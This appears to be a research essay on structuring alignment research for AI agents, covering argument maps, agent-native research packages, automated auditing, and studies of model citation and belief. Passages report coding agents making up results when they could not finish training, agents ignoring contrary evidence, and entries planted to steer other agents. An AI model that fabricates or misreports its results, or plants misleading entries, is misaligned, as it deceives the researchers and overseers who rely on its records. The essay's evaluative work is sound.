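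Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, published after the original report, describes a proposal that rewards reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a possible world that fits the footage, then answers as if that world were real. Its answers vary, but they don't depend on what is true. If someone had recorded the proposal without the counterexample, the map would have shown the proposal as unrefuted.

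The rule accepts a claim that nobody has examined by default, because it has no attackers, but one doubtful objection may be enough to reject a claim that twenty people have tried to break. This is the rule's most serious weakness for a registry that volunteers or language models fill in. Storing reviews as entries would help an agent tell a claim that survived criticism from one that never received any.

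### Modeling Transformative AI Risks

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to map a whole debate in this way. It extended the diagram in Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* to cover more arguments about catastrophic risk. The project published its first results as a series of forum posts, Davidmanheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021), followed by a summary, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, in June 2022.

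The map has nodes for disputed hypotheses, research agendas and catastrophes, grouped into modules on subjects such as how advanced AI might arrive, how fast it might improve and how people might lose control of it. An arrow from one node to another means that learning about the first should change one's probability for the second, but the first need not support or cause the second. One path runs from whether advanced AI will act like an agent, to whether it would try to modify itself or design successors, to whether its abilities might grow very fast, and then to the risk of catastrophe.

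The team planned to turn this diagram into a calculation. Experts would supply a probability for each node, and the software would draw many random samples from those probabilities and count how often each outcome occurred. Users could replace the experts' numbers with their own. Dung's rule can't do this because it doesn't represent degrees of likelihood.

The second stage progressed much less than the first. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post in the series, explains that the team couldn't sensibly ask for probabilities until they knew that experts understood the questions in the same way. They borrowed a method from anthropology called pile sorting, in which a participant sorts cards with terms from the field into groups and explains the grouping while an interviewer asks questions. At the time of the post, the team had tried it only among themselves and hadn't worked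 out how to summarise the results except through long discussion.

The map runs on Analytica, a commercial software package. The software maker's undated page *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?* says that project member Aryeh Englander was working with the company's staff to quantify some parts of the map, but it gives no results.

Meyer, whose thesis attempts to automate the project, blames the amount of manual work. In the chapter, Meyer estimates that formalising one argument takes 200 to 400 expert-hours, or five to ten weeks of full-time work for one person, and says that updating a model meant rebuilding nearly all of it. The figures are rough, since Meyer inferred them from team reports and the complexity of the models. Meyer also describes structured expert interviews as part of the process, which fits poorly with the team's own post. The complaint about updating is still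 plausible, because simpler registries have fallen behind even though each entry takes far less work.

Meyer's system uses language models to extract the structure of an argument in Argdown and then add probabilities. This produces a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable's probability depends on the variables pointing to it. According to the thesis, this reduces weeks of work to minutes, though Meyer calls the extraction imperfect and the validation preliminary.

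The chapter summarises Joe Carlsmith's argument that AI systems might seek power as six premises with probabilities of 0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.65. It gives a total risk of about 5%, but the six numbers multiply to 6.4%. Either a premise has the wrong number or the total comes from somewhere else. A program could check the multiplication in every entry in a registry, which would be much harder if the numbers were scattered through a hundred pages of prose. Somebody would still have to open the original to find out which number is wrong.

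### Would an agent find more in a graph?

Ordinary text search should do well when the answer is in one place. An agent that asks what a human-predicting reporter is will find the passage in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that defines it. It is harder to find which of the proposed penalties fail if the human labels contain errors, because Christiano and colleagues state the assumption of error-free labels only once, before they introduce the five penalties. A search for "complexity penalty" would probably return the passage on that penalty and miss the assumption it relies on. In a graph, each penalty links to the assumption, so the agent finds all five by following the links backward.

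This advantage holds only if the links are complete. If nobody linked the consistency penalty to the assumption, the agent would see four penalties and have no reason to suspect a fifth. A miss in text search is easier to recover from, since the relevant words are still in the document and a second query may find them.

Liu and colleagues' tests can't show how much a graph helps on its own. Besides links between claims, their package adds code, settings and raw results that the paper leaves out, and any of these could explain a better score. A cleaner test would give two copies of an agent the same claims in the same number of words, one as prose and the other with links, and ask each copy both kinds of question. It should also count how often each copy relies on a claim that a recorded counterexample has refuted, which is the mistake the links are meant to prevent.

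### What a node leaves out

The usual objection to argument maps is that splitting a conceptual dispute into nodes strips out its content. MTAIR's experience supports this. One question in its map is whether "mesa-optimisers" (trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal) will emerge. The team notes in its post on elicitation that researchers disagree about what the word means, so their answers "will not reflect the same claims". An average of those answers would be a precise number that didn't answer any particular question. People who aren't already worried about mesa-optimisers can hardly answer, and leaving them out biases the result.

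People can also disagree about which nodes a map should contain. Meyer says that each of the project's models represented one worldview, so comparing two worldviews meant building two models. A critic who thinks a debate is framed in the wrong terms can't make that objection within the map, because every node already uses those terms.

The project team argues, in a passage Analytica quotes, that conceptual models need breaking into "pieces that are each understandable, discussable and debatable". Their experience supports this to some extent. The ambiguity about mesa-optimisers was already in the prose, and the team ran into it because they had to write one question that everybody could answer. That is a good argument for making the map, but a weaker one for letting an agent rely on the map without the text it came from.

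A node can accompany the prose instead of replacing it. *Broadening the Scope of Nanopublications* proposed letting authors attach English sentences to their entries because many claims don't fit into triples. *The Research Object Suite of Ontologies* (2014) describes micropublications, a related format that records claims in the researchers' own words and links them to evidence and other claims. If each node links to the exact passage it summarizes, as in the format for review comments, the map serves as an index to the argument, and an agent can read the passage before acting on the summary.

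ARC's practice suggests when even this is enough. Christiano and colleagues leave many steps informal, but they require that someone could make any step precise if challenged. They also count a counterexample only if the AI understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer and knows that the answer is wrong. They don't yet need a formal definition of knowing, because every counterexample so far is a clear case. When researchers agree on what would count as a counterexample, as they mostly do here, little meaning is lost in turning the text into a graph. When they disagree, as with mesa-optimisers, a registry could give each definition its own node and make every claim depend on the definition it uses. Two researchers who meant different things by the word would then have separate claims that don't attack each other.

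## Do agents learn more from a structured package than from the paper?

Of the formats described so far, Liu and colleagues' research package, the Agent-Native Research Artifact, has the most test results. In their tests, AI agents answered more questions correctly and reproduced more experiments with the package than with the published paper and its code. The tests used machine-learning papers and engineering tasks, with almost nothing from alignment research. The package also contained extra content, so it is hard to say how much the structure helped.

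### Inside a package

A package is a folder of plain-text files. Besides the short summary that an agent reads first, it has four parts:

- Logic: the problem, the claims, plans for the experiments that test them, practical tips and related work. Each citation has a type, so an agent can tell a baseline to beat from a definition that the work borrows.
- Code: usually just the core of the new method, with notes on each setting. If the engineering is the contribution, the package keeps the full codebase and an index of what each file does.
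- Exploration history: a tree of questions, experiments, decisions, dead ends and changes of direction.
- Evidence: exact results tables and training logs.

The experiment plans contain no results, so someone can give an agent the plans and the code, withhold the evidence, and test whether the agent gets the same result without being able to copy it.

Liu and colleagues keep their own project in this format. One of its claims looks like this, slightly shortened:

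- Statement: records of dead ends produce the largest accuracy gap in the whole evaluation.
- Status: supported.
- Provenance: AI-executed.
- Falsification criteria: the records bring no measurable improvement on questions about failures, or a gap under 10 points.
- Proof: pointers to the results of two tests.
- Dependencies: one earlier claim.
- Tags: exploration graph, negative knowledge.

The falsification criteria are a good idea because an agent can see what would count against a claim before it runs anything. But a criterion can set a test that the claim is very likely to pass. Here, the comparison agents had no source of information about failures, so a gap under 10 points was unlikely. A program can check that the field contains text, but not that the claim could realistically have failed.

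The provenance field has four possible values: the researcher stated it, the AI suggested it, the AI carried it out, or the researcher revised an AI suggestion. An AI suggestion keeps its label until the researcher confirms it. Unlike the publication information in a nanopublication, the labels don't identify the model involved, though Liu and colleagues suggest adding the model's class later.

### Who writes it

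Few researchers would fill in all these files by hand. For new work, Liu and colleagues provide a "Live Research Manager", a set of written instructions that a researcher loads into an ordinary coding agent. It stays silent while they work, then does three things at the end of each session:

1. It scans the conversation, code changes and outputs for anything that matters to the research.
2. It sorts each event into one of seven types, such as a decision, a dead end or a claim, and files it with a provenance label. Anything it can't classify goes into a holding area.
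3. It reviews the holding area and promotes observations that the researcher seems to have settled.

The manager treats an observation as settled if the researcher explicitly agrees with it, an experiment resolves it, or later work relies on it. It also treats an observation as settled if the researcher changes the subject, leaves no question open and doesn't return to it for five turns. This signal is weak, since people also drop a subject because they forget it or run out of time. The manager handles disagreement more carefully, keeping both observations when a new one contradicts an old one and leaving the researcher to decide between them.

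The compiler for existing papers is also a set of instructions for a coding agent. The agent takes a paper and any other available material, such as code, an expert's marking scheme or logs of earlier runs. It strips out the narrative, writes the logic files, extracts or writes the code, and reconstructs the exploration history. A program then checks that required fields are present and links resolve, and the agent fixes any failures, usually within two or three rounds.

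The compiler's rules require at least eight nodes in every history, including one dead end. Many papers report no failures, so the agent has to build the dead end from a rejected alternative or from an experiment that removed part of the method. The rules also forbid inventing anything, but requiring a dead end gives the agent a reason to overstate what the paper reports. A dead end built this way is less informative than one recorded when the attempt failed.

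### Answering questions

Liu and colleagues built their tests on two benchmarks. PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published machine-learning papers. Experts have broken its 23 papers down into 8,921 small requirements, such as using the right learning rate or running the right comparison. RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, has seven open-ended engineering tasks, such as making a program on a graphics processor run faster. Each task has an automatic score, and METR has published records of many agents' attempts.

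The first test asked 450 questions, 15 for each paper or task. Three kinds of question covered different information:

- Fidelity questions asked for facts that the paper should contain, such as a reported result or the reason for a design choice.
- Configuration questions, on PaperBench only, asked for the exact settings needed to rerun the work.
- Failure questions, on RE-Bench only, asked what people or agents had tried and abandoned.

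A fresh copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each question from the package, and another answered it from the paper and any available code. RE-Bench tasks have no papers, so a language model wrote a paper-style account of the official solution instead. Claude Opus 4.6 then compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it right, partly right or wrong.

| Questions | Number | Package | Paper and code | Extra sources behind the package |
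|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, PaperBench | 230 | 96.7% | 89.8% | Expert requirements |
| Fidelity, RE-Bench | 70 | 92.1% | 51.4% | Logs of earlier attempts |
| Configuration, PaperBench | 115 | 92.6% | 67.8% | Expert requirements |
| Failures, RE-Bench | 35 | 81.4% | 15.7% | Logs of earlier attempts |
| All | 450 | 93.7% | 72.4% | |

The last column shows the main difficulty in interpreting the result. The failure questions are about events in the logs, and only the package included material from the logs. The results on these questions show that agents can find failures in a package that records them, but an agent with a plain list of the same failures might have done just as well. The configuration questions have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues estimate that the papers fully specify only 45.4% of the experts' requirements. The compiler could read those requirements, while the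 comparison agent had to search the paper and the code for the same details.

The RE-Bench fidelity questions look like a fairer comparison, but the paper-style account omitted much of the technical detail, so the 51.4% score reflects that account more than papers in general.

The fidelity questions on PaperBench are therefore the closest to a test of format alone. Agents using the package scored 6.9 points higher on them, or about 16 more correct answers out of 230. They also read about 12% less text per question, because the summary directs them to the right file. These questions make up about half of the test but account for only 3.5 points of the overall 21.3-point gap.

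Even the 6.9 points may not be entirely due to structure. The question writers drafted one set of questions from the paper and another from the package, then merged them, so some questions may favor the package. The comparison agent also had to read a PDF. Giving it a plain-text copy of the paper would have shown whether agents gain from the four-part structure or just from text that is easier to load.

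The project's own log has a more direct sign that arrangement matters. At one stage, Liu and colleagues had added so much material to the packages that agents got worse at answering questions about failures. They hoped that cutting the code folder to about a third of its size would bring accuracy back to around 80%, but accuracy stayed at 57.5%. They recorded this as a dead end and concluded that even 200 extra lines of notes can stop an agent from finding the failure records. If they are right, a registry that includes every available detail may make its most useful entries harder to find.

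### Reproducing experiments

The second test used the 15 PaperBench papers that have public code and need a manageable amount of computing. For each paper, Liu and colleagues set ten tasks of increasing difficulty. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent had only the package, and the other had the paper and the original code, which PaperBench normally forbids. Opus 4.6 marked the results against 1,743 of the experts' requirements, with no indication of which agent had produced them. Hard tasks counted three times as much as easy ones.

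The package agent scored 64.4% and the comparison agent 57.4%. The gap grew from 4.9 points on easy tasks to 8.5 on hard ones. Liu and colleagues report that the package agent scored higher on eight papers, tied on five and scored lower on two.

A serious problem with this comparison is that the compiler had access to the expert requirements when it wrote the packages, and the judge then marked the agents against requirements from the same source. This favored the package agent. The comparison still shows that the missing details help, because both agents had the same tasks and the same model. But it can't show how a package would do if the compiler had only the paper and code, as it would for most alignment papers.

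The published scores for individual papers also support a smaller advantage than the headline 7 points. They average 61.6% for the package and 56.0% for the paper and code, a gap of 5.6 points. The eight reported wins seem to include a paper labelled "ftrl". The text reports a 6.1-point advantage for the package on that paper, but in the table the comparison agent is ahead by 38.8% to 33.0%. Going by the table, the package won seven, tied five and lost three. Liu and colleagues give a p-value of 0.028, meaning that a difference this large would be unlikely if the two sources were equally good. The same test on the scores in the table gives about 0.12, which is much weaker evidence.

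Each agent apparently had one run per paper, so a single engineering decision could determine a result. On a reinforcement-learning paper, the package agent rewrote the method in a different software library and trained 17 models. The comparison agent struggled with the original software and managed only three training attempts before its budget ran out. The package may have helped by providing the core method without the old software around it, but the package agent might also have made a luckier choice.

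One of the papers, which studies how direct preference optimisation makes a language model less toxic, is close to alignment research. The package agent scored 76.2% on it and the comparison agent 55.0%. However, the comparison agent made up results on this paper and one other when it couldn't finish training, so the gap may partly reflect one bad run. The package agent also made up results on one paper.

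The log records one paper on which the agent completed one task out of ten with a package that contained pseudocode, and all ten with a revised package that contained real code. An alignment registry that described training methods only in words might therefore be much less useful for reproduction than one that included a working script. Liu and colleagues thus revised at least one package after seeing how agents did on a paper in the test, which tends to make the final scores higher than they would be on new papers.

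Nobody outside the group seems to have repeated either test as of October 2026. A third test, in which agents tried to improve on earlier solutions, had mixed results. The format has at least one early user. He, Liu and Chen (2026) report in *From Prose to Properties* that a special issue of the journal *Decision Sciences* requires a package with each submission. They also describe alternatives, most of which check finished research instead of storing it. *ExecutableClaims* turns a paper's numerical claims into small test programs. *MechEvalAgent* uses several agents with checklists to assess research on the internal workings of models, a subject closer to alignment.

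### Checking packages automatically

Liu and colleagues propose three levels of checks to tell whether a package is sound. First, a program looks for missing fields and broken links. Second, a language model scores the package from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as whether the evidence is relevant to the claim. Third, an agent reruns small versions of the main experiments without seeing the reported results.

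To test the auditor, they planted five errors in each of the 23 PaperBench packages. The auditor found 95 of the 115.

| Planted error | Found | Could a simple program find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim cites an experiment that doesn't exist | 23 of 23 | Yes |
| Claim has lost its falsification criteria | 21 of 23 | Yes |
| Experiment points to a claim that doesn't exist ("orphan") | 5 of 23 | Yes |
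| Claim stretches a narrow result to cover everything | 23 of 23 | No |
| Claim recommends an approach listed as a dead end | 23 of 23 | No |

The auditor missed most orphans because it works through the claims one at a time, and no claim leads to an orphan experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest using a program to find them instead. The perfect scores on the last two errors are more encouraging, because detecting those errors requires some understanding of the content. But the errors were deliberate, and a researcher who overstates a result in good faith is likely to do it more subtly. The detection counts also don't show how often the auditor objects to a sound claim.

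The auditor's grades were much less reliable than its findings. Every package contained planted errors, yet the auditor rounded its average score up just far enough to reach the acceptance threshold for 17 of the 23. It marked 22 of the 23 claims that recommended a dead end as critical errors but didn't lower the relevant score as far as its instructions required. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model should list the problems and a fixed rule should calculate the grade.

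He et al. take a similar approach to individual claims. Their work isn't independent of the package proposal, because their second author, Jiachen Liu, is the proposal's first author. In their system, someone (in practice, an AI agent) first declares what a claim compares, over which cases and with what allowance for rounding. Fixed code then reads the numbers from the evidence folder and decides whether the claim holds, fails or remains undecided.

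One paper, on making model training more efficient, claimed that its method trained 8.4 times faster than a rival. The training times in the evidence were 5,128.3 and 592.1, a ratio of 8.66, and rounding can't explain the difference. The paper's authors confirmed the mistake. A reader could easily have missed it, because the 8.4 figure appears in a sentence and the table contains only the training times.

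The system could decide 40 of the 243 claims in 33 packages. Of these, 32 held and eight failed. Four of the failures came from the papers or their data and four from the packages. In one package, the compiler had swapped two column headings, which the automatic structure check missed. In two others, it had removed the hedge from a claim, so the evidence no longer supported it. The fourth claim was the package's own analysis and didn't appear in the paper. One in ten of the decided claims failed because of the package. The sample is small, and the system can only decide claims about numbers in tables, but the result gives some idea of how often compiling a paper introduces an error.

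The system couldn't test 189 of the claims, and He and colleagues judge that most of these need some other kind of check. Much of alignment's conceptual work would probably fall into this group. For example, an evidence folder couldn't settle whether a complexity penalty rules out a reporter that predicts human answers, because that dispute depends on counterexamples, not measurements.

### Can people still read it?

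Writing for agents could make research harder for people to check. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind support agent-native records but warn that experts may be unable to follow long agent logs, and that relying mainly on such records could hinder human oversight, especially in sensitive fields. The project record that Liu and colleagues kept while writing a single paper had 114 nodes of exploration history, 38 session logs and 94 observations still in the holding area.

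Liu and colleagues answer that the package replaces the paper only as the master copy. An agent can generate a paper, slides or a conversation from it to suit the reader. Tomašev and colleagues propose much the same remedy and add that people should save some of these generated papers at milestones so that they can cite a fixed version.

This would make the research easier to read, but not clearly easier to check. A person reading a generated paper trusts the model that wrote it, just as an agent trusts the compiler, which sometimes swaps columns and drops hedges. Packages omit hedges by design, so a model writing a paper from one would have to work out again how cautious each sentence should be. The paper and the package can also stop matching. In one place Liu and colleagues say their own history has 114 nodes and in another 94, presumably because the record kept growing after they had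 written part of the text.

The better argument for packages is that a person can check a single claim quite easily. The files are plain text, and each claim points to its experiment, which points to the results, whereas a reader of an ordinary paper might have to search an appendix and a code repository. Tomašev and colleagues also note that records of what agents did could help with AI safety, because they let people see more than the finished result. They can only do so if the records are honest. In alignment research, the agent that did the work may be of the kind whose honesty is in question, and if it writes both the package and the paper, the paper is not an independent check on the package.

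Neither group seems to have tested how well people do at this. An experiment could reuse the auditor's planted errors: give some reviewers the package, some a paper generated from it and some both, and count how many errors each group finds. Until then, it would be safer to have fixed code, not a model, copy the results tables from the evidence folder into any generated paper, so that at least the numbers people see match the record.

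## Which features of a text make a model find it, believe it and act on it?

The chance that an entry has uptake is the product of the chances that an agent finds it, reads it, accepts it and acts on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the agents that need an entry find it. Of these, 80% have it in the context window when they choose a method, 70% of those accept it, and 30% of those change what they run:

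0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.084

Only about 8% of the agents would do anything differently because of the entry. If every agent found it, about 17% would. Even if every agent found, read and accepted it, only 30% would.

The studies below cover commercial web search, question answering, coding and scientific data analysis. The closest to alignment research are two case studies of agents doing machine-learning research. None of the studies tested records of alignment research, so any implications for an alignment registry are inferences.

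### Finding

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 700 commercial questions every day for 90 days and collected 468,037 citations. They compared pages on the same website so that a popular website's advantage wouldn't distort the results. A page whose best paragraph matched the questions one standard deviation better got about 16% more citations, and a similar improvement in the title was associated with 14% more. Lists of frequently asked questions, summary boxes and structured markup made no reliable difference. These features seemed to help in comparisons across websites, apparently because the most-cited websites use them more often. So tags on a web page probably won't help an agent that arrives through a search engine, but they still help one that can query the registry directly.

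All the page features together, including how well a page matched the questions, explained only 2.8% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited different pages on one website. Chen and Koudas then sent the questions again through an interface that shows the model's searches. How often and how high a page appeared in those searches explained 32% of the variation. On average, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question and cited three, all from its own search results. It cited 44% of the pages ranked first but only 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20.

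Maintainers can't tune an entry to one search phrase, because ChatGPT writes mostly new queries each time. When it answered the same question twice in a day, the two sets of queries overlapped by only 2.7%. Its ranking correlated more with similarity of meaning than with shared words, though neither explained much of the order. A title that states the finding in a full sentence will probably work better than a label such as "DPO failure 12".

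ChatGPT also added a brand name to its queries 67% of the time if the underlying model would have recommended that brand without searching, and 11% of the time otherwise. Research agents may well search for methods the same way. If so, an entry about a familiar method should have the method's name in the title, while an entry about an obscure method should lead with the problem, since an agent is unlikely to search for a name it doesn't know.

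New entries are also at a disadvantage because models favour prominent papers. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the real papers that ten models cited had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, depending on the model, while the medians for the fields were between 50 and 100. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models also preferred recent work, short titles and prestigious venues. According to *Citing Less Critically* (2026), the preference for highly cited work is strongest when a model is citing a paper to support a claim.

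This preference could come from a paper's fame or from its content. To separate the two, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, showed eleven models random sets of 30 papers, drawn from 120 real papers on knowledge distillation (training a small model to copy a larger one). The models saw the real titles and abstracts, but with invented authors, shuffled years and no citation counts, and could cite at most ten papers from each set. The most popular tenth of the papers received 23–30% of the citations, compared with about 16% under random choice. Models from three companies largely favoured the same papers and preferred core methods to applications. Eight experts who did part of the same task showed no such shared preference, but one of them did most of that work, so the comparison with people is weaker than the comparison among models.

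Better wording didn't seem to remove this preference. GPT-5 mini kept nearly the same favourites after other models had paraphrased every title and abstract, and when Alemohammad and colleagues swapped the texts between records, the preference moved with the text. This is a problem for alignment records, because many useful results are narrow, such as the failure of one training method on one model. But in pilot runs without the limit of ten, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no measurable favouritism. This suggests that a registry should keep entries short enough for an agent to load all the relevant ones, so that it doesn't have to choose.

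Even a citation doesn't show that a page contributed anything to an answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) measures separately whether a search tool cites a page and how much of the page ends up in the answer. ChatGPT cited fewer sources than Google or Perplexity but drew more on each of them. So a log showing that an agent opened an entry is weak evidence that the agent used it.

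### Reading

Loading every relevant entry can make a model less accurate, because accuracy generally falls as the context grows. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and finds a median accuracy loss of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. Most models also became more likely to invent answers about things the documents didn't mention.

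Researchers disagree about why performance falls in long contexts. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) attributes the fall to length itself, since it occurred even when the model could retrieve all the relevant information and nothing distracting remained. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) attributes it to competing statements. In its tests, adding one statement that gave the same item a different value multiplied the loss by 9 to 110. The amount of text explained only 2–8% of the variation in the loss, while the share of attention that stayed on the right passage explained 35–58%. The five models in that study were far smaller than those behind current research agents. Both explanations could be right, because looking up a value is a different task from solving a problem with it.

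If conflicting statements are the main thing that misleads models, permanent entries such as nanopublications are a problem, because an agent that loads both an entry and its correction has two values for the same result in its context window. The archive can keep both, but a search should return only the current version, with a link to the older one.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports that four leading models gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers long before their context windows were full. An agent may therefore use an important entry poorly if it finds it at the end of a long search, which is a reason to put the few most important entries in the briefing.

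The best tests of whether such a briefing helps come from coding. Many software projects now include an AGENTS.md file, which gives coding agents an overview of the project and instructions for working on it. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 438 tasks based on real software issues. On every task, they compared agents that had no file with agents that had a model-written one. On 138 tasks from less well-known projects, they also tested files written by the projects' developers.

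| File | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, 300 tasks from popular projects | −0.5% | +20% |
| Model-written, 138 tasks from lesser-known projects | −2% | +23% |
| Developer-written, the same 138 tasks | +2.4% | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in success rate was statistically significant. The agents read the files and followed them. They used a packaging tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more files, which explains the extra cost. But the overviews didn't get them to the relevant code any sooner, presumably because agents can explore a project well enough without them. The length of the file made no significant difference either.

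*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared coding agents that had no context file, the whole file in every prompt, or a set of topic pages they could open when they wanted. The pass rates were, in that order, 53%, 56% and 56% for Claude Code and 59%, 57% and 53% for OpenAI's Codex. These differences are small enough to be noise, but the study had only 17 tasks, and in Khatri's simulation it would have missed even a 30-point effect 43% of the time. The near misses, where a solution failed only a few tests, are more informative. Khatri attributes them to weak engineering, such as choosing the wrong design, rather than to missing facts about the project.

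A warning in one project's file that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes did seem to change what an agent did. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file, 2.4 times with the file in its prompt and 1.7 times when it could open the file itself. Khatri found this pattern after the fact, in one agent working on a handful of tasks, so it needs a proper test. But the effect is plausible, because the agent couldn't easily have learned how slow the tests were without running them.

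An alignment registry should probably favour information that an agent can't easily work out for itself. An entry should give the unexpected result and the resources spent on it, and leave out the textbook explanation.

### Believing

An agent that reads an entry may still reject it, particularly if other documents disagree. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) tested which real web pages models believed when the pages gave conflicting answers to questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. A page's relevance to the question influenced the models much more than its stylistic features did. The models tested are now old, but the result suggests that an entry should answer a specific question and not rely on a scholarly tone.

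The order of the documents can matter too. Chen and Koudas gave the small models behind ChatGPT and Gemini the same eight sources in different orders. ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of its answers when the source came first and 43% when it came last. Position made no difference for Gemini's model. Since a maintainer can't know which model will read a list, it is safest to put the best-supported entries first.

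Chen and Koudas also tested whether brand and publisher names affect a model's judgement. Each model ranked five products, with the names either shown or hidden. Every product had a factual profile of the same length and an excerpt from a third-party source. Showing the brands changed the rankings two to three times as much as repeating the prompt did, while showing the publishers changed them 1.3 to 1.6 times as much. Brand names affected the rankings even when the prompt explained that they had been assigned at random. One profile appeared in ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and in 39% under another.

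Stated provenance seems to count for little, at least when it's only a name. Alemohammad and colleagues similarly found that invented authors and shuffled years accounted for about 5% of the differences in GPT-5 mini's preferences, mostly because of the surnames, which had no connection to the papers. Weighing evidence is different from choosing products and citations, so a model might pay more attention to a field marked "nobody has checked this". Until somebody tests that, it would be safer for the registry's software to act on the field, for instance by leaving unchecked entries out of the default search results.

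A model's existing beliefs have a much larger effect. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, with the data needed to answer them. In some copies of the data, they removed the evidence for the right answer or reversed it to support a different option. Agents running on three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the data pointed to a different answer, the agents followed it in only 61% of runs.

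To see whether prior knowledge was the reason, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. The agents then followed the reversed data in 93% of runs, up from 58% with the names visible. They could evidently analyse the data, but when they could see the names they often relied on what they remembered instead. Some of that resistance is reasonable, because data that contradict well-established biology may be wrong. But in most of the runs where the agents kept the original answer, they didn't mention any conflict.

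An entry that contradicts common practice is likely to face the same resistance. A registry can't hide method names, because agents need them to search. Its maintainers can at least write in the entry that the result goes against the usual expectation, then give the measurement and the conditions under which it held. This would make the conflict harder to pass over without comment, though Zhang and Li didn't test such a warning.

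### Acting

An agent may believe an entry without acting on it. When Zhang and Li removed the evidence from their tests, the agents said in 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. Adding an explicit option, "the provided data are insufficient", more than halved the credit the agents received for unsupported answers and didn't reduce their accuracy on the intact data. A planning template for research agents could similarly include "don't run this experiment" as an ordinary choice.

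The problem also affects research agents, not just models answering multiple-choice questions. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, analysed more than 25,000 agent runs in eight areas, from simulating molecules to working out the layout of a hidden circuit. The agent ignored some of the evidence it had gathered in 68% of the logs, and never updated a belief in 71%. It revised its view in response to contrary evidence in only 26%. These figures depend on the judgement of one language model, which labelled the steps in each log. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which newer models have since overtaken. But Zhang and Li's agents ran on models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5, and showed a similar weakness.

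Studies of more recent agents doing open-ended research suggest the same. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examines 64 attempts at open scientific problems. Agents accepted results despite contradictory evidence, and when they noticed that they had missed a requirement, they often recorded this and carried on. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, experts found the agents' initial hypotheses cogent and interesting, but the agents struggled to find a new approach after experiments refuted those hypotheses. The second study covers machine-learning research, the closest this evidence comes to alignment.

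One possible reason is that agents rarely write down what they believe. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an ordinary agent that formed a hypothesis, tested it, collected evidence and moved on to the next hypothesis without ever stating a belief and updating it. The paper proposes a protocol that makes the agent record a probability for each hypothesis before and after testing, so that changes of mind are visible. The protocol can't guarantee that the tests were hard, so a hypothesis that keeps its high probability may be true or may only have passed easy tests.

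Keeping better notes doesn't help an agent much on its own. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) asked agents to explain patterns in data generated by a hidden mechanism. They told some agents to record each finding with its conditions, its evidence and what might falsify it. These fields are similar to those of a registry entry, but they raised the score by only about two points on 40 tasks. Giving the agents ready-made summaries of how the results varied with the conditions raised it by ten. Unlike an agent's own notes, a summary from somebody else can include what the agent overlooked. This is fairly encouraging for registries, since their main purpose is to pass on what others have found.

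How much detail an agent needs may depend on the task. Ríos-García and colleagues pasted parts of earlier runs into an agent's history before it began. On routine tasks, one or two steps from a successful run improved its performance. On tasks where the agent had to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying a molecule from its spectra, only a nearly complete successful run helped. A short entry might therefore be enough to correct a setting, but an entry meant to guide an open-ended investigation should link to a full account.

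### An entry written for all four steps

The earlier entry on direct preference optimisation (DPO) could be rewritten like this:

- Title: DPO on a small set of answer pairs can make the behaviour it is meant to strengthen rarer.
- Result: refusals by Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. This contradicts the usual expectation.
- Conditions: few pairs; the figure comes from one model.
- Action: if you plan to use DPO with few pairs, try it on a small sample first. If the good behaviour becomes rarer, stop and train toward the good answers only.
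- Source: Razin and colleagues (2024) for the figure; a human researcher's proposal for the advice on training.
- Checked: not yet.

The old entry advised "consider training toward the good answers only", which an agent could accept without doing anything. The new version names something to run and a result that should make the agent stop. Its title mentions both the method and the problem, so a search for either could find it. Listing other behaviours the lesson could apply to would help agents that search by type of failure. The pilot run is an untested addition and should have its own source and label in a real registry.

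### The cost of being easy to believe

The features that lead a model to find, believe and act on a true entry work equally well for a false one. A false entry may be an honest mistake, something made up by an agent that couldn't finish its run, or something that a person or an agent planted to steer other agents. AI search tools already draw on material of uncertain origin. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that, in an audit of 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, four of them cited pages that a detection tool classified as AI-generated. Such pages aren't necessarily false, and detection tools make mistakes, but the audit shows that being machine-written doesn't keep a page out of the answers.

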